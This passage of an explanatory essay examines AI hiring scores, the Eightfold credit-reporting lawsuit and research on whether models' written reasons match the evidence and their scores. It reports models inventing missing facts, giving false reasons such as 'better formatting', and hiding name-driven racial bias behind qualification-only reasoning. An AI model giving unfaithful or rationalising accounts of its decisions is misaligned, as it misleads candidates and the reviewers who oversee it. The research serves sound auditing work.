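Their case depends on two definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A consumer report can cover someone's character or personal characteristics as well as their debts, if one of its expected uses is deciding whether to employ them. If Eightfold and its scores fit these definitions, applicants must be able to review and correct the scores. The complaint quotes a 1969 Senate report, which warned that a person who doesn't know why he was rejected "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges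 against him". Stoyanovich makes a similar argument for her labels.

In *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the law firm Fox Rothschild considers the applicants' argument stronger the further a tool goes beyond organising facts, such as job titles and dates, into judging a candidate's qualities. The applicants also rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau wrote that a company could count as a reporting agency if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm or drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score. According to Jacobs in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, the Trump administration later withdrew that guidance.

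Eightfold disputes both the central factual claims and the legal argument. Its spokesperson, Kurt Foeller, said that the software uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide, and that the company does not "scrape social media and the like" (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, 2026). In April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a further brief, Eightfold denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and said the act was a lasting solution to a different problem (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

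Much therefore depends on who evaluates the applicant, and with what data. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares Eightfold to a seller of database software, which does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in the product. The comparison suits a tool that only stores and sorts applications, but it is less convincing for one that evaluates applicants. The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing, which claims more than 1.5 billion data points and names LinkedIn and GitHub among its public sources. But Eightfold could have trained its model on other people's public profiles and still have scored Kistler only on what she and the employer provided, as it says it did.

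The applicants filed in a California state court, and the case is now in a federal court in northern California, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the judge has had the full arguments on dismissal since 9 July and cancelled an August hearing, choosing to decide from the written filings. No ruling had been reported by early October 2026, and the court has made no findings on the facts.

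A win for the applicants would also affect employers. Under the same act, an employer whose background check turns up a problem must give the candidate a copy of the report and time to respond before making a final decision. Mondaq points out that background checks usually come after a conditional offer. If a score is a consumer report, the duty would begin at the automated rejection, which affects far more people. Some employers could not comply now, because the vendor holds the score and will not release it, or because someone has already deleted it.

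But a copy of a report does not explain a score. A candidate whose report said only "2 out of 5" would know that she had scored low but would find nothing in it to correct. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law at Washington University, told Kulp that the act would provide "only limited transparency", probably too little to ensure that such systems are fair. The suit could win applicants a right to dispute their scores but not the information that would make a dispute worthwhile.

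### What candidates can correct themselves

Candidates are well placed to catch false statements in the reasoning. A reviewer with a hundred applications must search each transcript to check them, while Brandt has one page to read and remembers what she said. She would also read that page if her score fell below the cut-off, in which case a recruiter might never look at it.

She is in a weaker position on the planning score because she would need the rubric to see that it is wrong. Employers have reason to keep the rubric private. Martens and colleagues warn that an explanation can reveal confidential information, such as a bank's income threshold for a loan. A candidate who knows that a start date and a later check earn a 4 can mention both in the next interview, whether or not they happened.

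Appeals also correct only scores that are too low, because nobody appeals against a score that is too high. Suppose that 25 of 100 candidates have wrong scores, 13 too low and 12 too high. If all 13 underrated candidates appeal and win, the number of correct scores rises from 75 to 88, but the 12 overrated candidates keep their advantage. In practice, some of the 13 will not appeal, and some candidates with correct scores will. A reviewer still has to decide each appeal, and can make a correct score wrong by giving in to a confident candidate.

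### Reasons persuade people to accept the score

Martens and colleagues, 17 researchers mostly in business and information systems, think explanations can be vital, but they worry about convincing explanations that accompany bad advice. People already tend to follow automated recommendations, and an explanation that fits their beliefs gives them another reason to do so. In the paper's example, an explanation gives a doctor an illusion of understanding. The doctor follows flawed treatment advice because nothing in the explanation conflicts with the doctor's own view of the case, although the model itself does.

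The false reason for Brandt's communication score could work this way. A recruiter who believes that good coordinators keep their supervisors informed will find "did not tell the supervisors" a sensible reason for a 3 and may not check whether it is true of Brandt.

If the reasons given for wrong scores are as convincing as those given for right ones, reading them can't help a reviewer tell which scores are wrong. Reviewers will accept more of both, which can still raise accuracy if they used to change many right scores to wrong ones. The argument does not apply to Brandt's planning score, where the reason contradicts the score. The argument's strength depends on what share of wrong scores come with convincing reasons.

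Commercial incentives make the concern more serious. Woodruff and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations could raise users' trust and satisfaction, both of which a vendor can easily measure. Recruiters who trust a system may renew the contract whether or not they correct its errors. However, Martens and colleagues argue mainly from examples in medicine and credit, so their warning does not establish how reviewers of job candidates behave.

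### Reasons are written to fit the score

A reviewer who resists persuasion and checks every claim may still learn nothing about how the score was produced. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank cites employment stability as the reason for a refusal, although its model never used that information. Such mismatches can arise when a program separate from the model produces the explanation. Some explanation tools can also list different factors as important when they are run twice on the same decision with different random starting values. A reviewer who sees only one list would not know that another run could produce a different one.

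An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, stayed longer in her job and borrowed less. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. They call this kind of explanation cherry-picked. The same could happen with Brandt's score of 4 for conflict resolution. If fluent wording produced it, someone who handled a dispute equally well but spoke less fluent English might get a 3, with the reason that the agreement was "not clearly described". A reviewer could find each page acceptable and see the problem only by comparing the two.

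Supporters of contestable scores can fairly reply that a reason need not be faithful to help a reviewer correct a score. If the sentence about planning leads a reviewer to check the rubric and change the 2 to a 4, it has been useful, whatever produced the 2. The candidate can also reasonably ask for a score that the evidence and the rubric support, without asking how the software arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when the question is about the system, such as whether it marks people down for their accent, age or sex. Stoyanovich's proposal that managers should see the factors and change them also depends on faithfulness, because removing a factor that the model never used would have no effect.

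### Test the system, or build a simpler one

Philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that explanation is often the wrong thing to ask for. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding its effects, because they have evidence that the drugs help patients. London would judge medical AI the same way, by measuring its accuracy and reliability for the particular task.

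For hiring, this means comparing scores for many candidates with careful human ratings or with later performance at work. This can reveal errors that no single explanation would. For example, if a system underrates planning whenever candidates describe shift work, the reason it gives for each score may look acceptable, but comparing a few hundred scores with expert ratings would show the pattern. HireVue ran this type of test when it compared its models with human raters.

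Other tests measure differences between groups. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covers Eightfold's match score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. For tools that give scores, the audit must compare how often members of each sex and ethnic group score above the median. This requires no explanations from the system, but it does not test whether the scores are right. Two groups can score above the median equally often even if many of the scores in both are wrong.

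The comparison with medicine also has limits. Doctors can follow the patients they treat, but employers never find out how the candidates they rejected would have performed. A test across many candidates gives only an error rate, so an employer that knows 25 of 100 scores are wrong still doesn't know whether Brandt's is among them. Participants in the British citizens' juries that Woodruff and colleagues describe also treated medicine differently, ranking accuracy above explanation in healthcare but not in the other situations they discussed.

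Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can follow directly, without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a completely faithful explanation of a complex model would have to be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She cites an example from criminal justice, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

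Parts of a hiring system can meet this standard, such as a total from a fixed formula or a rule that rejects nurses without a licence. But Rudin's claim that simple models are often just as accurate mainly concerns data that are already meaningful facts, such as age or number of offences. A spoken answer has to be turned into facts first. Whether Brandt set a start date could be one input to a simple planning score, but if a language model reads the transcript to decide that, its mistakes carry over into the score. Stoyanovich, on the other side of the debate, takes a compatible position. She would let AI identify clear matches with stated requirements and leave subjective judgments to people.

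### Where the views part

The disagreement about whether scores can be contested starts with how closely the AI's reasons match its scores and the candidates' own words. If most wrong scores come with a false statement or a reason that contradicts the rubric, reviewers and candidates have an error they could spot. But if the reasons given for most wrong scores contain no false statements and fit the rubric, reading them carefully will mainly reassure people.

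When a score is biased, those who regard the reasons as rationalisations expect the text to cite acceptable factors even though something else influenced the score. Stoyanovich's labels are based on the assumption that the factors shown to managers are the ones used to produce the score. A counterfactual test can show which view is right about a particular detail of an application, by changing that detail and comparing both the score and the reason with the originals.

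Even accurate and faithful reasons are useless to a reviewer who doesn't check them. Article 14 is based on the assumption that trained people will check the reasons, while Martens and colleagues fear that they will often just agree. Only experiments with reviewers can show which view is right.

The critics also disagree about whether better design would help reviewers find and correct errors. Martens and colleagues want to improve explanations and fit them to the people who use them, so evidence that today's written reasons fail would not refute their position. Quotations, labels for missing evidence or totals that a reviewer can recalculate might still work. Rudin objects to any simplified account of a complex model, however well designed. That objection does not apply to a quotation that only sends the reviewer back to the transcript, because it makes no claim about the model.

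## Whether the stated reasons match the evidence and the score

Paula Brandt's page has one false reason and another that contradicts its score. Studies of real models and products have found both kinds of error. They provide much less evidence about how often either occurs in ordinary use, and even less about whether the stated reasons produced the scores.

### What the reasons say about the candidate

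The clearest figures on evidence accuracy come from a test by Roy and colleagues, who constructed 210 résumés. For each of the 14 jobs, they began with a résumé that showed only the required qualifications. They chose three of these qualifications and made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or all three. They also made seven stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications, such as experience with Docker for a backend engineer. Four language models assessed each résumé 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

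When the models labelled the evidence for each qualification, all four reliably detected added qualifications but were much less reliable at detecting missing ones. With three required qualifications removed, detection ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of these misses may be fair guesses, since an engineer with three years of backend work has probably written SQL. But an employer who asks whether a résumé shows SQL needs to know if it doesn't, and a guess hides that. The experts who checked the résumés didn't always agree with the researchers either. About 80 per cent of their 186 judgments went in the intended direction, even though the edited text was highlighted.

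Brandt's communication score has the opposite fault, because the system reported a gap that wasn't there. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) measured this error outside hiring. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile, and the models had to name an option they had ruled out and state what its profile lacked. When a model named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact about 32 per cent of the time. All the models were small and available for anyone to download, so the rate may be lower in commercial hiring software. Still, they made this error with profiles far shorter than most interview transcripts.

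A recruiter who reads only the pages of high scorers will mostly find overlooked gaps, because these help the candidate. Candidates harmed by an invented gap will be among those whose pages the recruiter doesn't read.

Reasons can also be false about how two candidates compare. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés written for real job advertisements. In some pairs the candidates were equally qualified, because the researchers had copied a résumé, reworded it and added different signals of race and gender. The models could decline to choose, which was the right answer for these pairs. On software engineering résumés, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99 per cent of them, Gemma 3 12B in 37 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent.

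The researchers then read the justifications that models gave when they chose a candidate. In some, the model wrote that the candidates were equally qualified but then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Castleman and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They suspect that training models to answer questions decisively encourages it.

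If a model prefers one of two candidates with the same relevant qualifications, any reason it gives must be false or irrelevant. The models did better when there was a real difference between the candidates. When one candidate had a single extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one in roughly 90 per cent of pairs, and in most of the rest it declined to choose. All nine models are now more than a year old, and the larger ones generally did better, so newer models may make fewer of these errors. But close calls between similar candidates are common in hiring, and reviewers most need accurate reasons in those cases.

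### Scores and decisions that don't follow from the reasons

Roy and colleagues conclude that models' decisions often don't match their justifications, but they counted such cases only in tests where someone tried to manipulate the system, so they give no rate for ordinary requests. In ordinary requests, they asked each model separately for a score out of 100 and for a decision to shortlist or reject, so these two results can be compared. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which each result moved in the right direction after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

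| Model | Average score fell | Shortlisted less often |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 |

The missing qualifications nearly always changed the scores, but for two of the models they mostly did not change the decisions. MiniMax-M3 kept shortlisting the backend engineer even though the score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The score and the decision were consistent with each other, because 59.5 is above the model's own cutoff of 53, but neither matched the job description, which listed the missing qualifications as required. A reviewer who checked only whether the decision fitted the score would find nothing wrong.

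MiniMax-M3's labels are also hard to reconcile with its scores. The labels caught the missing evidence about a quarter of the time, yet the weaker résumés scored lower in 13 of the 14 jobs. The missing skills, or just the thinner text, may have lowered the scores, but the labels usually failed to record the cause. These results show that one model can give a reviewer quite different accounts of the same résumé, depending on the form of the question. They don't show that a label printed beside a score would contradict it, because the labels and scores came from separate requests.

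The campaign group Privacy International tested free trial versions of two commercial recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in early 2026 and published its findings, *Humanless Resources?*, in July. On Talenteria, it set a screening question about coding languages, with Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answer. The test candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL. Talenteria's software gave this answer one star out of four and marked it "No match". The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the candidate had named languages not on the list.

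The explanation is accurate, but "No match" does not follow from it, because the candidate had named three of the five expected languages (JS is short for JavaScript). The explanation also suggests that the candidate lost credit for knowing extra languages, which few employers would want. A recruiter who read it could therefore find two faults that were not visible from the one-star rating alone. Talenteria (2026) replied that such questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country.

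In another of the group's tests, a Manatal score rose from 60 to 70 per cent after the employer added a language requirement, although the CV named no languages. The increase may have been reasonable, because English was one of the acceptable languages and the system could have counted a CV written in English as evidence. But the platform gave no reason for the increase, so the recruiter could not tell whether it was a sensible inference or a mistake.

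### When a second run gives a different score

Privacy International mainly tested whether the same application gets the same score. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members wrote CVs, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The group created ten identical listings for each job and sent the same CV to all ten. It repeated this with CVs that ChatGPT had written, and had the staff members give scripted answers in Talenteria's automated video interviews.

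| Material submitted repeatedly | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's own CV, Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's own CV, Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Legal officer's scripted interview, Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV by ChatGPT, Manatal | 55% | 78% |

Manatal was steadier with the technologist's own CV, giving it 28 per cent eight times out of ten. The interview scores are weaker evidence than the CV scores, because the interviewing software sometimes repeated a question or stalled, so the sessions were not quite identical. When the group set a cut-off of 6 on Talenteria, two of the identical legal officer CVs scored below it while others passed, although the trial software left those two unsorted instead of rejecting them.

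Talenteria accepts that there may be "some variability" and points out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It says it has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family and now draws more specific criteria from the job description, and that recruiters can override the match score. Manatal did not respond. The figures therefore describe two trial products at one time, and don't give a rate for the industry or for Talenteria's current product.

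But they raise a question about any reason given for a score that varies between runs. The facts in a CV are the same on every run, so a reason that only cites them can explain the CV's average score but not why a particular run departs from it. One Talenteria summary for a legal officer cited less than three years of relevant experience, below a seven-year threshold for a higher score. That might explain why the scores centre on 6 or 7 rather than 9, but not why one copy of a CV gets 5.5 and another gets 7.23. If the cut-off is 6, the run decides the outcome, and a rejected candidate who hears that she lacked experience has learned only part of the reason, because someone with exactly the same experience passed.

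A reason can explain part of *e* if it also changes from run to run. The summaries on both platforms varied in wording between identical candidates. Suppose seven out of ten runs on Brandt's answer mention the email to her supervisors and give her a 4 for communication, while three miss it and give her a 3. Comparing the reasons would show the reviewer where the scores diverge and which runs are wrong. If the page shows only one run, the reviewer has no sign that another might have taken the email into account.

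Software can remove the variation by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. Rastogi's models ran this way and gave the same answer in all 1,264 repeats of an unedited question. But a repeatable answer can still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the instructions are worded. In a test by Castleman and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B chose the stronger candidate in 96 per cent of software engineering pairs, but in only 69 per cent after a person rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. An employer who removes the randomness and always uses the same wording won't see that another wording would have given a different score.

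Averaging several runs brings the score closer to *m*, which may itself be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Averaging made each model's scores more stable, but in most comparisons they were still less accurate than a second trained human rater's. On a 1,000-point scale, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models averaged 219 points on the same essays, and changing to another version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a different model, so two candidates for the same job could get equally good reasons but different scores because one applied before an update.

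### Testing a reason with counterfactual edits

Even when a score is stable and the stated reason is accurate, something else may have caused the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An unsound explanation cites something that had no influence, and an incomplete one leaves out something that did. These two problems need different counterfactual tests.

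A researcher can check the stated reason for Brandt's 4 in conflict resolution by deleting the private conversation from her answer and scoring it again. If the score stays the same, the conversation may still have contributed to the original 4, because another detail could earn the same credit. The researcher can test whether the reason is complete by keeping every fact and changing something the reason doesn't include, for example by rewriting the answer in less fluent English. If the score drops to 3, fluency affected it and the stated reason is incomplete.

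Scoring each version once is rarely enough. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between one original score and one edited score then has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so a real drop of half a point would be hard to distinguish from random variation. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(0.5²/20 + 0.5²/20), or about 0.16, and the same drop would be clear.

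An edit can also change a model's answer regardless of its content, and Rastogi's experiment controlled for this. When a model had rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked the question again. In a separate run, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Rastogi also tested each sentence in the profile of an option that the model had not mentioned.

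In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. Its stated reason for ruling out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a death date to that profile, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*, so the stated reason had influenced its choice. It was still a poor reason, because the question was about two other films. One way a faithful explanation can help a reviewer is by revealing bad reasoning.

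Across 387 questions with four options each, the missing fact drew the model to the edited option more often than the irrelevant sentence did. For every case in which only the irrelevant sentence had this effect, there were about 3.6 in which only the missing fact did, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 8.3. But the difference was not statistically reliable when Rastogi used six options, or with three other models. The most reliable result, which did not depend on the stated reason, was that with six options the same irrelevant sentence attracted more choices in the profile the model had named than in one it had ignored. Without the irrelevant sentences as a control, some of that effect would have looked like proof that the stated reasons mattered.

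Researchers can sometimes learn about an explanation's faithfulness without editing a fact in the résumé. Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés and asked for the stronger one, then reversed the order. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. If reversing the order reverses the choice, a justification that mentions only qualifications is incomplete, even if what it says about them is accurate.

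Privacy International ran a rougher test of the same kind with CVs written by ChatGPT. These described the same two people as the human-written CVs, but ChatGPT had the job listing and reused its language. The ChatGPT CVs scored higher on both platforms, even though one had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of the education. Talenteria denies any intentional preference for AI-written CVs, but accepts that a CV closely tailored to the wording of a job description may appear to fit it better. If matching terms raise a score, a summary that mentions only experience leaves out part of the cause. The test cannot measure how much matching terms contributed, because the two kinds of CV also differed in content.

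### What research on faithfulness has found

Tests of faithfulness mostly come from outside hiring, and their results are mixed. In one kind of test, someone reads a model's explanation and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. If the explanation describes what the model relies on, the prediction should usually be right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this approach to argue that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour.

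In one example from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person would earn more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main factor. When the researchers kept the occupation the same but changed the person's race and marital status, which the explanation had not mentioned, the model reversed its prediction. Explanations that are informative on average can therefore still mislead a reviewer who is deciding a particular case.

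Another approach is to ask the model for the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits meant to change their own decision about a text, and the researchers checked whether the decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often and were better at picking out the evidence that people considered important, so their explanations improved in substance as well as appearance.

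When the researchers used a prompt that guided models with rationales, the proposed edits became smaller and closer to human reasoning but less faithful. Employers have good reason to ask for explanations that follow the rubric and resemble an assessor's notes, because reviewers can check those more easily. But this result suggests that asking for them could make the explanations look better while telling the reviewer less about how the system reached the score.

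Rastogi's survey of earlier work reports similar findings. In some studies, the reasoning a model wrote before its answer left out something that had influenced the answer. Studies of whether explanations let people predict a model's behaviour have had conflicting results, and faithfulness varies with the type of explanation, the model and the task. A model whose explanations are faithful about films or incomes may therefore not give faithful explanations about planning at a parcel depot. An employer could run the counterfactual tests with its own rubric and system, but would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

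### Halo effects in AI scores

A halo effect could undermine all the reasons on a page at once. If one overall impression of Brandt produced all three of her scores, the page would be presenting a single judgment as three. The sentences about the private conversation, the supervisors and the call log could then each cite the right kind of evidence and still be rationalisations.

Direct evidence from hiring is scarce, and noise could explain the AI tool's lower correlations between answers in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. The most careful measurement comes from essays. Sunkavalli's models scored each of 977 Brazilian essays on five competencies. A good writer may deserve high marks on all five, so a correlation between the marks does not prove a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate the expected score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's harshness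 and the competency's difficulty. Without a halo, the differences between actual and expected scores should be unrelated across competencies. If a model that marks an essay unexpectedly high for grammar also tends to mark it unexpectedly high for argument, that suggests a halo.

When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The models could still have a substantial halo, since the human raters had one too. The first comparison had suggested that the models' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but those raters had scored different essays on a different rubric. Asking for each competency in a separate call halved the models' halo, which supports using separate calls but shows that they don't remove the problem.

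Agreement with human ratings on each criterion is a poor way to rule out a halo effect. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of writing by language learners, some models gave only an overall score. Those scores matched human ratings of individual aspects well, and for some aspects they matched better than scores from models asked about that aspect. This may reflect a halo effect, or learners who are good at one thing may tend to be good at others. In either case, a vendor's planning scores could agree with assessors' planning scores even if its system had never distinguished planning from general ability. HireVue's correlation with its raters would not by itself rule out a halo effect.

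A single impressive detail can have a related effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers added a line to descriptions of business models saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed them. The famous names shifted the language models' ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. A well-known employer on a CV might similarly shift a candidate's planning score, although the experiment did not involve job candidates. Such a shift may not always be an error, since a backer's record could provide some information about a business.

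Researchers could measure halo in hiring more directly with counterfactual edits than with correlations. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence in which Brandt emails her supervisors. Her communication score should fall, but her planning score should not change, because the planning rubric requires only a division of work, a date and a later check. If the planning score also falls, evidence for one criterion has affected the score for another. The stated reason for the planning score might stay the same, because its description of the plan would still be true.

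### When a true and sufficient reason is enough

Someone who only wants the right score for Brandt can again argue that a stated reason doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If the reason is true and the facts in it are enough for that score under the rubric, the score is justified, whatever caused it.

The reply is strong when the rubric specifies exactly what earns each score. Once a reviewer has confirmed that Brandt's plan meets the requirements for a 4, 4 is the correct score, whether the software was responding to the plan or to her vocabulary. A second run that gives her a 2 is wrong and doesn't weaken the case for a 4.

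Whether the cited facts are sufficient for the score depends on the whole answer, though. If Brandt had added that she abandoned the new rota after three days, the same facts would still be true but might no longer justify a 4. The reviewer has to read beyond the cited passage, because a stated reason can include favourable evidence and omit whatever would overturn it. Low scores are even harder to check, because no single passage can confirm that she left something out.

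The stated reason also has to justify that score and no other. "Less than three years of relevant experience" may be true of the legal officer, but it fits a 5.5 as well as a 7.23. Unless the employer's rubric converts years of experience into points, the reason justifies at most a broad range of scores, and a cut-off in the middle of that range makes a distinction that the reason can't support. Similarly, in a ranking, a true account of one candidate's strengths doesn't show that she should be above someone who scored 0.1 points lower.

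A true and sufficient reason for each score doesn't show an employer how the system treats people in general. Suppose less fluent speakers get a 3 for the same plan that earns fluent speakers a 4. Every 4 still has a true and sufficient reason. A reviewer can find the error in the 3s by applying the full rubric to each one, but the employer can't tell that the next group of candidates will face the same penalty without knowing its cause.

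## Whether the reasons reveal bias

The written reasons may not reveal that software favours one group of candidates. Most reviewers would notice a reason that cited a candidate's race, for example, but the most direct test in hiring found no such reasons, even in decisions that the researchers already knew to be biased.

### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. They changed only the name and pronouns, so a Black and a white candidate, or a man and a woman, had identical careers. They also used four wordings of an instruction warning the models not to discriminate.

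The warnings worked in a bare version of the task, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points at most. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. They suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

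Asking the models for reasoning did not reliably remove racial bias. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had Meta's description and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. It returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. An employer who ran the test without the 10 per cent limit would have concluded that written reasoning removed the bias.

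Karvonen and Marks then checked the models' written reasoning in the settings with significant gaps. They searched it for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The model's decision changed with the name for 63 résumés, and its reasoning for these never acknowledged race or gender.

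One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with an electrical engineering degree and about 20 years' experience. The candidate got an interview as Tamika Williams but was turned down as Todd Baker. The reasoning listed the military background and the résumé's format as concerns both times. The reasoning for Williams also included that her skills were transferable and cited her long experience as a reason to interview her, while the reasoning for Baker cited his lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason against him.

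A recruiter who read only Baker's page would see an ordinary rejection. The contradiction is obvious only when you compare it with Williams's page, and employers don't receive the same application under two names. Even this pair proves little, because a model can change its answer between identical runs. The evidence of bias is the gap across all the résumés. The warnings against discrimination may help explain why no reason mentioned race, since such a reason would have openly broken the instructions.

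Searching for words about race works only if someone already suspects that race affects the decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a broader method, which tests many concepts for an effect on a model's decisions and looks for effects that the model does not mention. Some tests will show an apparent effect by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence when it runs more tests. It found unstated biases in hiring decisions, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the models Karvonen and Marks tested. However, it relies on language models for much of the rating, so it can inherit their mistakes.

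### Editing the model to find the cause

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the models' internal information about race and gender contributed to the gaps. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each model and averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for those about white people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

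They then removed the differences between candidates along each direction. If **v** is an activation, **u** is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edited activation is:

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose this value averages 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. The edit sets the value to 4 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied it in every layer, to every piece of text.

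The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in all the settings the researchers tested, and usually below 1 point. This is stronger evidence about the cause than any written reason, because they changed the suspected cause and watched the decisions change. It still doesn't prove that the direction represents only race.

A test with colleges makes race a more likely explanation. The researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the edit reduced this gap too, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other texts. Removing names from applications would therefore not have removed the bias.

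The edit lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points and raised its overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Raising the less favoured race and the less favoured gender by 11 points each would have increased the overall rate by only about 11 points, so the edit probably changed more than the bias. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could use it on four openly available models but not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that buys scores from a vendor would need the vendor's help to use it.

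### Other audits find other biases

The direction of the bias depends on the model and the test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was typical of white Americans in one and Black Americans in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it advanced the white-named candidate 953 times and the Black-named candidate 443 times, a gap in favour of white names equal to 2.12 per cent of all pairs.

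The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also asked for one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning where they could, so we can't tell from these small gaps how the same models would behave if they were given a company description and asked for reasons.

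Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found a different pattern in Singapore. They wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, for a total of 4,100 including the originals. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did best and Malay and Indian candidates worst. When the models scored résumés one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found.

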